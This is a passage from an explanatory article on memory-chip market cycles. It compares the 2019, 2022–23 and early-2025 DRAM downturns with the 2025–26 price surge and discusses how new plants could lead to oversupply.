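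In 2017 and 2018 cloud providers bought heavily, and chip makers expanded. The providers then cut their orders, and DRAM revenue fell by more than a third in 2019. The resulting glut kept contract prices falling in July 2019 while spot prices jumped.

The slump of 2022 and 2023 was deeper. People had bought PCs and phones during the pandemic and didn't need new ones, so device makers stopped ordering while the plants kept running. Quarterly DRAM revenue fell by more than 60% in nine months, from about $26 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to less than $10 billion in the first quarter of 2023, which new supply alone can't explain.

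More supply can lower memory prices even when demand holds up fairly well, as happened in early 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*, TrendForce expected in December 2024 that increased supply would push server DDR5 prices down by 3–8% the next quarter, after a rise of the same size the quarter before. The extra DDR5 came partly from production lines that had made DDR4, so it didn't require new factories. Laptop makers had also stocked up before possible American tariffs, which made the fall in prices worse.

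DRAM revenue fell by only 5.5% in the first quarter of 2025, to $27.01 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. By the fourth quarter it had nearly doubled, to $53.58 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The extra supply had caused the dip, and demand from data centres ended it within months.

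In its main forecast for 2028, TrendForce expects server shipments to grow more slowly but not fall, which is closer to early 2025 than to 2022. Its pessimistic forecast, in which companies use up stock and neoclouds cut investment, looks more like 2019. Which forecast comes true depends more on what cloud providers do in the months around a plant's opening in Idaho or Yongin than on the opening date itself.

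Prices also have much further to fall this time. Before this boom, the largest quarterly price rises were around 35%, according to DRAMeXchange, but DRAM prices rose by 53–58% in the last quarter of 2025. According to TrendForce, server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025 and was due to reach 3.7 times its end-of-2025 price by the end of 2026. That would make it about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

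Memory makers often cut production in a slump, but usually only when prices get close to their costs, and prices are now far above that point. Based on the gross margin Micron reported for the spring of 2026, its average price could fall by about three quarters before the margin returned to its level of a year earlier, if costs stayed the same. Makers would still have good reason to run their plants at full capacity through most of such a fall, and each new plant would add to the surplus.
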